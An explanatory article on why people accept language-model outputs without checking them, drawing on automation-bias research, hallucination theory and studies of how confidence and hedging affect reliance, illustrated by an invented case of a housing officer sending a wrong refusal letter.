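# Blind trust in language-model outputs and the loss of effective human oversight

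## What blind trust is and what a working check requires

Blind trust in a language model means acting on its output as if it were authoritative, without checking it or thinking it over. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use them for work where a wrong answer can hurt someone else, including medical notes, legal filings, software and decisions about public benefits. Researchers study why people accept such answers, whether anyone looks at them before they take effect, and what happens when nobody does.

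In a simple, invented example of blind trust, a housing officer in an American city has a public housing application from a family of four. The officer pastes the family's details into a chatbot and asks whether they qualify. The chatbot answers clearly that their income is over the limit. It also drafts a refusal letter that gives the limit in dollars and cites the regulation. The officer skims the draft for tone and sends it. But income limits for public housing depend on the area's median income, and the limit in the letter was for a different area. Checking the local table would have shown the officer that the family qualified.

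Real models make errors of this kind. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. Feng asked each model all 153 questions twice. On 10 questions, Claude gave the same wrong figure both times, and that figure was another state's current limit. GPT did this on 25 questions. For example, it gave New York's limit when asked about infants in New Mexico. Many other wrong answers were the right state's figure from an earlier year. Feng ran the models without web search and with little or no reasoning, so the error rates may be higher than an officer would see with a full chatbot.

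Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It covers 459 scenarios about SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. Models in its current ranking can search the web and ask follow-up questions, and the best score in October 2026 was 76.93%. In an earlier round, published in June, models averaged 28.2% with neither aid, 32.7% with search alone and 52.7% with follow-up questions alone. An officer who pastes in a few details and takes the first reply gets little of the benefit of follow-up questions.

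### How a chatbot produces a refusal letter

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents in the first stage of training, called pre-training. Given the beginning of a text, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it, and repeats the process until the text is complete.

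Predicting text can draw on a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that begins with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model can continue it reliably only if it has learned in training how to multiply. But a false statement can also be a likely continuation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a number on this. They turn a model into a classifier: if the model gives a statement a probability above a set threshold, the classifier labels it valid, and otherwise an error. They then prove that

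error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter. Where the training data offer no pattern that separates true from false, the classifier does badly, and so the model must write falsehoods. Birthdays are their standard case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was correct. One area's income limit for one year is a similar sort of fact, because few documents repeat it and little else in the data would reveal it.

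A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers have the model complete dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely. This removes many errors, but the model still guesses, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gives a better average score however small *p* is. This is one reason models still present false or invented content as fact, which is usually called hallucination.

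Post-training also sets the tone of the guess. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three openly available models as they played 275 roles. Along the main dimension on which that activity varied, the models' default assistant was close to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and far from bards and ghosts. This finding concerns the models' internals rather than readers' reactions, but it fits what Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe as expert mimicry, in which citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing signal authority. A human specialist who wrote the officer's letter would normally have looked up the limit first, but the chatbot's letter reads the same whether or not the chatbot looked it up.

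### Who answers for the letter

Many people think of a chatbot as a tool that does what its user asks. In *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) consider what would follow if that were true. A tool has no goals of its own, and they consider it fundamentally safer than a system that does, because its behaviour extends its user's intentions. But well-meaning people make mistakes with powerful tools, and a tool depends on its operator both to start it and to watch over it. The absence of goals therefore "merely shifts the burden of responsibility onto the operator". The chatbot in the example had no aim of refusing the family and no stake in getting the limit right, so it was up to the officer to question the figure.

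The argument depends on how tool-like the system is, and *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, the opening post of the same series, raises doubts about that. It describes language models as partly simulators of human writing and partly agents. It also observes that a user's control weakens as a tool takes over more of the work. A spreadsheet user enters every formula, while someone using an AI financial assistant states a broad aim and leaves the strategy to the system, which saves effort but also reduces oversight. By asking the chatbot whether the family qualified, the officer handed over the judgement as well as the search for information. The officer could instead have asked where to find the local income limit and then made the comparison by hand.

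### Overreliance, appropriate reliance and blind trust

Overreliance is accepting or acting on a model output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues, who review several decades of research on it, also count delegating a task to a system that should not have it as overreliance. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

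All of these terms describe what people do. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of somebody or something. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds another motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. Despite its name, blind trust also describes conduct. An officer who has a low opinion of chatbots but sends the letter unexamined because forty more are waiting has still shown blind trust.

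Blind trust differs from overreliance in that it concerns how the person reached the decision, regardless of whether the output was correct. If the chatbot's figure had been correct, sending the letter unchecked would still have been blind trust, but it would not have been overreliance, and the family would have lost nothing. If the officer had looked up the limit, misread the table and sent the wrongful refusal, that would have been overreliance without blind trust. A clearer table would help only an officer who opened it. Blind trust also differs from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other available information, because a person can act blindly with no other information in view.

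### What the officer would need

The officer is what engineers call a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what a system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) emphasise in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having such a person does not make the review reliable. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that an overseer must meet together to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

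Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that recommends which students a university should admit, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report the problem. The housing officer has this kind of power because no letter goes out until the officer sends it. The officer's choice would make no difference if the housing authority's software closed the application as soon as the draft appeared, or if a supervisor reinstated every refusal the officer held back. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options.

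Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. The officer needs the family's file, the current limit for the area, and some idea of how chatbots go wrong. In the example, the officer could have gathered all of this in a few minutes. Checking is often harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long passages of text may have no single right answer to compare them with, and that providers tell users to double-check but give them almost no way to do so.

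What the checker asks also matters, because an officer who checks a denial letter only for truth can approve one that misleads. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a test case under the actual federal rules for public housing. A family has assets above $100,000 and also owns a suitable home, and each fact bars admission on its own. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained the denial by citing the assets and left out the home. The explanation was true and the citation correct, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 models for denials with several independent reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did no better than chance at finding the explanations that would leave an applicant stuck. A strong model found them when asked whether acting on the explanation would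 work. The leading commercial models avoided the fault in 92 to 99% of such denials, so the choice of chatbot makes a large difference.

Someone with the power and the knowledge may still fail to use them. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive to the task. They imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Similarly, an exhausted officer on the fiftieth near-identical letter of the day could have the table of limits open on the screen and not look at it.

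Fitting intentions require the officer to want to prevent wrongful refusals and to give that aim proper weight against others. Malice would violate this condition, and ordinary incentives can too. The officer uses the chatbot to get through a caseload but is also supposed to catch its errors, and Sterz and colleagues warn that this kind of role conflict can distort an overseer's intentions. Accountability can also backfire, because an officer who must write a report for every departure from the system's output may let a doubtful refusal stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same conditions, recommends making the overseer's job motivating and satisfying, since designers cannot directly create good intentions.

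The four conditions rest on conceptual argument, not experiments, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions still bear on the claim that responsibility passes to the operator. On this account, a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and a responsible person also needs fitting intentions to be an effective overseer. If an employer supplied a chatbot but no current table of limits, the employer would share responsibility with the officer who used it. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow similar lines. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The officer in the example has a weaker excuse than overseers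 without a meaningful choice, having had both the power to hold the letter back and easy access to the right figure.

### How many errors a check stops

A wrong letter does no harm if somebody checks it, recognises the error and stops the letter in time. Let *v* be the share of wrong outputs that somebody checks, *d* the share of those that the checker recognises as wrong, and *s* the share of recognised errors that the checker stops before they take effect. Then

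share of errors stopped = *v* × *d* × *s*

A check here means comparing the output with something outside it, such as the table of limits or the family's file. Reading the draft for tone does not count. The product is exact even if the steps influence one another, because *d* covers only checked outputs and *s* covers only recognised errors.

With the illustrative values *v* = 0.5, *d* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.9, officers check 50 of 100 wrong letters, recognise 30 as wrong and stop 27. The other 73 reach applicants, even though officers checked half the letters and stopped nearly every error they recognised. The table compares this office with one where blind trust is the rule and officers check only 2 letters in 100.

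| Office | *v* | *d* | *s* | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers check half the letters | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27% | 73% |
| The same, with perfect detection | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 45% | 55% |
| Blind trust | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Blind trust, with perfect detection | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 98.2% |

If officers caught every error in the letters they checked, the office that checks half its letters would stop 18 more wrong ones, and the office that checks almost none would stop fewer than one more. Training officers to spot errors, or having the chatbot show its sources, will achieve very little where officers check almost no letters.

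The conditions of Sterz and colleagues correspond loosely to the three rates. Intentions and self-control largely determine whether a check happens at all, epistemic access whether it finds the error, and causal power whether the finding changes anything. The match is imperfect, since a tired officer may both skip checks and overlook more errors. Raising one rate can also lower another. If a manager orders officers to check every letter but gives them no extra time, *v* doubles from 0.5 to 1. But if the hurry halves *d* to 0.3, the office still stops only 27 of every 100 wrong letters.

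## How blind trust differs from ordinary automation bias

People left automated advice unchecked long before chatbots existed. Psychologists who studied pilots called the problem automation bias, and later research on machine advice has largely kept their terms. Remedies tested in flight simulators should also work in housing offices if the housing officer's conduct is simply a new case of automation bias, but some of them will fail there if it differs in an important way.

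### Automation bias in the cockpit

By the early 1990s, computers on airliners calculated efficient routes, monitored the aircraft's systems and advised crews about faults. In a 1992 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire and had an automated checklist recommend shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. With a paper checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake. By 1996, Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka were calling this tendency automation bias.

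In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka (1998) distinguished two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

One experiment in the report measured both. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students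 followed 3.92 of them on average.

The aid still raised the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Evidently people can rely too much on a machine even while underestimating how good it is, which fits the earlier point that reliance and trust can differ.

Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is reduced monitoring of an automated system because the system has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. They argued that complacency and automation bias, which most researchers had treated separately, overlap and both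 depend on how people allocate attention. They also argued that both experts and novices are prone to them.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent experiment on automation bias in experts. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

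| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Both columns are for assisted reading, so the gap between them reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

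The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The review also describes a small eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

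Unlike the housing officer, these readers were not acting blindly, because each had the image on the screen and the job of assessing it. Automation bias can lower either the checking rate *v* or the detection rate *d*, whereas blind trust concerns only *v*. The flight students seem mainly to have checked too little (a low *v*), while the radiologists, who had to look at each image, probably missed errors despite looking (a low *d*).

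### The housing office with older software

Suppose the housing authority had bought a screening program in 2005 instead of using a chatbot. The program only uses a family's income, size and area to score how likely the family is to be over the income limit, and shows a warning if the score is high. The authority has tested it against several thousand past decisions and knows how often it is right. The officer has the family's file on the desk, with the local table of limits clipped to it. Under the job description, the officer makes the decision and treats the program's output as advice.

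Suppose a clerk enters the wrong area code for a family of four, and the program wrongly warns that they are over the limit. If the officer refuses them without opening the file, that is both a commission error and blind trust. If the officer opens the file, sees that the family is under the limit and still refuses them because of the warning, that is automation bias without blind trust. In an omission error, no warning appears for a family that is over the limit, and the officer admits them without noticing.

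The officer with the chatbot might differ from the officer with the program in four ways. The chatbot user may not check the answer at all, may have no independent evidence, receives reasons along with the answer, and may already trust the chatbot because it did well on other tasks.

Skitka's report already contains strong evidence that people sometimes don't check automated advice at all, even though this seems like the biggest difference from earlier automation bias. A student who follows a wrong automated instruction may have looked at the gauges and discounted them, or may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying an airliner when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which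 differed in how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

Students showed no overall preference for the computer, with an average of 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most chose it, whether or not it was the computer. A similar study about a car with a warning computer had an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other information before acting, not because they look and then dismiss it.

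The argument is indirect, because the students with the scenarios had nothing else to do, while those in the simulator were also working a joystick, and nobody recorded where they looked. Even so, failure to begin a check was a leading explanation of automation bias more than two decades before ChatGPT. Checking a chatbot's answer takes more effort. The flight students only had to glance at another part of the screen, and many apparently did not. The officer with the chatbot has to leave the conversation and find the right table.

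Definitions of automation bias differ on whether the person must already have contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes commission errors as following wrong advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information". On that definition, the officer with the chatbot made no commission error, because the officer had nothing that contradicted the figure in the letter. Skitka's wider definition includes failing to verify advice against other *available* information, and the table was available to anyone who searched for it.

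The circumstances differ under either definition. The pilots had their instruments and the radiologists had the mammogram, so they could check immediately if they had doubts. The officer could not find the local limit in the family's payslips. Some chatbot users do have the evidence they need, such as someone who asks for a summary of a contract they have. Users of other systems can lack it too, since a driver following a navigation system through an unfamiliar city has little to check it against. Lack of evidence is therefore common in chatbot use but not unique to it, and an employer can fix it by putting the evidence where the user will see it.

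**Receiving reasons with the answer.** Older decision aids also offered something like reasons. In the experiment described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the supposed AI showed its results with a heatmap laid over the breast image. The radiologists could switch the heatmap off and look at the same tissue themselves.

A chatbot's reasons are often harder to test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A heatmap can make checking easier by showing a radiologist where to look. The chatbot's letter supported its conclusion with a dollar figure and a regulation, both of which the officer would have had to look up. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily inspect a marked region of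 an image, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

Reasons also matter after the decision. With the screening program, the officer would have had to write the refusal and might have noticed the mistake while looking for the limit to quote. The chatbot wrote a complete justification, so the officer could answer a supervisor's "why?" without ever having worked out a reason. The difference from older software is large, but one of degree. Older software could fill in form letters, but someone had to write the template for each kind of decision in advance, whereas a chatbot can produce a tailored justification for almost any decision.

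Users can carry trust in a chatbot over from one task to another. The officer could come to trust the screening program only through its record of screening applications. Likewise, the supposed mammography AI made its ten correct suggestions on the same task as its later errors. But a chatbot that has translated letters and tidied up memos for months may seem dependable when the officer first asks it about income limits. Its record on those tasks is almost no evidence of whether it will give the correct limits for a particular area.

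Single-purpose software does not always come with good evidence either. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. They could count its errors because it had only one task. A general chatbot has no single error rate. A housing officer, for example, cannot infer from Vals AI's results on food-assistance questions how often the same model gets housing limits right.

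*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also identifies the range of subjects on which language models give advice as a difference from older automated aids. The cockpit and mammography experiments could not show whether users carry trust from one subject to another, because each involved only one system doing one kind of work. The gap in validation exists whether or not users carry trust over in this way, and it is the clearest of the four differences.

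### Offloading, surrender and autopilot

Some psychologists think chatbots have changed how users think as well as their circumstances. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from the common division of thought into System 1, fast and intuitive, and System 2, slow and deliberate. They add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the head by an AI. They describe several routes from a problem to a response, which the table applies to the housing officer.

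| Route | Where the reasoning happens | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 alone | Refuses on a hunch that the income is too high |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Feels unsure, finds the table and works out the answer |
| Cognitive offloading | The officer's own thinking, then AI assistance, then the officer's own thinking | Asks the chatbot where to find the table, then makes the comparison |
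| Cognitive surrender | A brief System 1 reaction, then the AI, then perhaps System 1 again | Has a vague impression, asks the chatbot and adopts its answer |
| Autopilot | The AI alone | Pastes in the file and passes on the answer without forming any view |
| Recursive or hybrid | Some combination, with corrections | Takes the chatbot's answer, tests it against the table and then uses it |

A user who offloads work to a machine hands over a limited task but still directs and judges the work, as an accountant does with a calculator. A user who surrenders accepts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny and no deliberation. Shaw and Nave see automation bias as narrower than surrender. They limit automation bias to specific errors of omission and commission, and describe surrender as "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence" in which the user may even come to believe that the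 AI's reasoning was their own.

Surrender and blind trust overlap heavily, but each can occur without the other. An officer who doubts the chatbot but sends the letter anyway to clear a backlog has acted blindly without adopting the answer as their own. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date out of curiosity, believes the answer and does nothing with it has surrendered without acting. Both can happen when the answer is correct.

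The distinction is clearer in theory than in the data. Shaw and Nave tested people on short reasoning problems that invite a wrong intuitive answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that was sometimes set up to give wrong answers. When they consulted it and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified following it as surrender and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading. But a participant might think hard about the chatbot's explanation, find it convincing and follow it, and the measure would still count that as surrender. It also cannot separate surrender from autopilot, because both lead to the same answer.

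### The case that surrender is an old finding

Aviation researchers used the term "commission error" for following wrong advice from a machine. Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender is therefore closer to this older concept than their definition of surrender is. A sceptic can add that Skitka's definition already included accepting advice without verifying it, that her scenario studies pointed to this as the cause, and that complacency covers people who stop monitoring a system because it has worked well for them.

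Evidence from medicine also suggests that the tendency extends beyond chatbots, and even beyond machines. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Many writers still use the old terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a section headed "Automation bias persists with new AI tools", and *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies* (2026), a scoping review, uses "automation bias or overreliance" for uncritical acceptance of automated suggestions. Others have coined alternatives to "surrender". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) calls handing over clinical reasoning itself "cognitive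 outsourcing", and presents its framework as a reworking of established ideas. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (2026) separates dependent from autonomous offloading. Several groups have given new names to much the same behaviour within a year, which is reason to suspect that the behaviour itself is not new.

Supporters of the new term can reply that earlier tools left the reasoning to the user. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines brought large gains in efficiency without the decline in retained knowledge that it found for generative AI. The study interprets that decline as surrender across a whole population, and the result is consistent with students having handed over the reasoning. But students who skip practice would learn less whether they had surrendered their judgement or had simply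 decided to finish their homework quickly, so the result does not establish which they did.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) gives a more precise version of the reply. A clinician can leave recall or the ranking of diagnoses to an AI and still judge whether the result is well supported and applies to the patient. The paper calls it metacognitive offloading when the clinician stops making that judgement too. This description is useful, but it would also fit a pilot who leaves fault-finding to a computer and no longer asks whether the computer is right.

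Complacency is a limited explanation because it requires a system that has usually worked, and the best evidence for it comes from people with competing tasks. An officer with little else to do might ask a chatbot about income limits for the first time and send the letter unchecked. Complacency in the strict sense does not explain this unless trust has carried over from other tasks. Surrender describes the officer's behavior but does not explain it.

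The results of a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews do not fit surrender well, because physicians given a fluent and capable chatbot did not adopt its answers wholesale. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. If the physicians with access had simply adopted its answers, they should have scored close to 92%. Some may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

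The sceptic has the stronger argument that the basic behaviour is not new. People accepted machine advice without checking it before language models existed, and no experiment described here demonstrates a new mental process. Shaw and Nave claim that users mistake the AI's reasoning for their own, which would be a real difference, but their main measures (accuracy, use of the chatbot, whether people followed it, and confidence) don't show whose reasoning people thought it was. The main reason to treat chatbots separately is the user's situation. Users often can't see the evidence, the chatbot's reasons are hard to test, and nobody has measured its reliability for the task in hand.

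### What each view predicts about remedies

If unchecked acceptance is ordinary automation bias, flight-simulator results should indicate what will help. Skitka tested several measures on 144 students in the same simulator, some working alone and some in pairs. With ordinary training, they followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions from the automated aid. Telling them in training that they must verify every instruction, adding a second crew member, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen each made no reliable difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, lowered the average to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors. An office that relied on these results would expect little from a banner telling officers to double-check and more from a lesson on how chatbots mislead people.

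The scenario studies suggest another remedy: showing people the competing information and how reliable each source is. RSNA reports that Dratsch likewise proposed displaying the AI's confidence in each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But Skitka's students chose well because the scenario included each source's reliability. The authority could give its officers such a figure for the 2005 program, but for a general chatbot it would first have to test the chatbot on housing applications.

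The surrender account puts more weight on restarting the user's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave found that small payments for accuracy combined with immediate feedback reduced surrender but did not end it, and they recommend aligning incentives and giving feedback. A cognitive forcing function, a design step that makes users think before they accept an output, serves the same purpose. For example, the officer might have to record a decision before seeing the chatbot's. Neither approach depends on the surrender account, though. *Trusting the Tool* describes cognitive forcing as an established way to reduce overreliance in AI-assisted decisions, and someone who accepted only the automation bias explanation could adopt it just as easily.

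The two accounts do differ about a simpler change, which is to have the software display the correct local limit beside every draft refusal. On Skitka's explanation, this should prevent many errors, because the officer would no longer have to look for the contrary evidence. If officers have stopped deliberating altogether, it should help much less, because they would have little reason to compare the two figures. The mammography experiment cannot settle this. Those radiologists were misled even with the evidence in front of them, but interpreting a mammogram takes expert judgement, whereas an income limit is a number. A better test would be a trial that displayed the limit to some officers, made others record their own answer first, and did both with a third group.

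Prompting people to think has another limit in an office like this one. Shaw and Nave's puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so a participant who stops to reason can find the error. The officer could not have worked out the area's income limit by reasoning. Without a table to consult, someone who pauses over the letter may become more comfortable with a wrong figure.

A housing authority can also address the differences in situation without deciding which psychological account is right. It could test a chatbot on its own past applications, allow it only for the tasks on which it did well, and connect it to the current table of limits. The chatbot would then be similar to the screening program of 2005, because its error rate would be known and officers could see the evidence. Officers would still be prone to the familiar errors of omission and commission, and these safeguards would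 not cover an officer who used a different chatbot.

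## Why a wrong answer can look trustworthy

The chatbot's refusal letter was fluent and confident, gave a reason, and cited a regulation. Features like these could lead the housing officer to skip the check (a lower *v*) or miss the error while checking (a lower *d*). They are useful to the officer only if they are more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

To tell whether a feature improves judgement, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a feature makes people accept 10 percentage points more of both. On yes-or-no questions, people using a model that is right 90% of the time would gain nine correct answers in every 100 and lose one. With a model that is right half the time, they would gain five and lose five. In both cases they would accept more of the model's errors and be no better at telling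 correct answers from wrong ones.

### Fluency and confident wording

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a 2026 review of psychological research, describes an operations manager who drafts emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends them. He cannot tell whether the translation keeps his tone or even his meaning, but it reads so smoothly that checking it feels almost unnecessary. As with the refusal letter, a model's text is fluent whether or not it is right, so fluency doesn't help a reader find the errors. This also makes the effect of fluency hard to study. The experiments described below compare fluent answers with other fluent answers, so none of them isolates that effect.

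Confident wording can lead people to rely on wrong answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes experiments in which participants decided whether to rely on answers from an AI called Marvin. In early rounds, they relied on 94% of answers that expressed certainty and 7% of those that contained a hedge. They also tended to rely on plain statements that contained neither. In a version where Marvin was overconfident, 66% of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were correct, but participants relied on 81% of them. Their performance continued to suffer after several rounds in which Marvin's wording matched its accuracy.

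### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's internal probabilities are usually a better guide to its accuracy than its wording is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice exam questions, and took each model's confidence to be the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They had a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions, then asked it whether each answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

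Participants read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They never saw the model's own confidence. Each of the 301 participants across the main experiments judged 40 answers.

When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates matched actual accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this the calibration gap, and on the multiple-choice questions it arose mainly because readers were too confident. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that readers' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. For a randomly drawn pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with only 59 to 60% for readers' confidence and 50%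 for guessing.

The questions were unusually hard for the models, which got only 50 to 63% of them right. Readers would be less overconfident about a current model that makes fewer mistakes. The discrimination gap depends less on how many mistakes the model makes, and it matters more to someone trying to spot a mistake.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while bare statements gave only the answer and a level of confidence in about nine words. The longer the explanation, the more readers trusted it, but the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same pairwise measure with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference small enough to be chance.

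Readers did respond sensibly to the wording. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because readers could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. When they overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The housing officer would be in a better position, because after a warning that the figure was doubtful, the officer could check the table of limits.

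### Stated uncertainty and its cost

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged answers by having participants answer yes-or-no medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine that was wrong half the time. The system hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") for some participants and impersonally for others. The table shows how often participants reached the correct answer.

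| Form of hedge | System right: no hedge | System right: hedge | System wrong: no hedge | System wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both forms of hedge reduced overreliance, but both also made people reject some correct answers. If the differences are due to the hedge alone, a first-person hedge improves overall accuracy only when more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, and an impersonal hedge only when more than about 43% are. Hedging every answer from a model that is wrong 5% of the time would therefore make its users slightly less accurate on a task like this. Doubting a correct figure would do less harm in the housing office, where an officer would probably spend a few minutes looking it up and then use it.

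First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) similarly warns that uncertainty cues can make people think less of a model and avoid its advice in general. Even with hedges, the system's wrong answers still misled participants. On the questions the system got wrong, participants with no AI answered 64.7% correctly, well above either group that saw hedges.

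Numerical scores did less well in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The experiment gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

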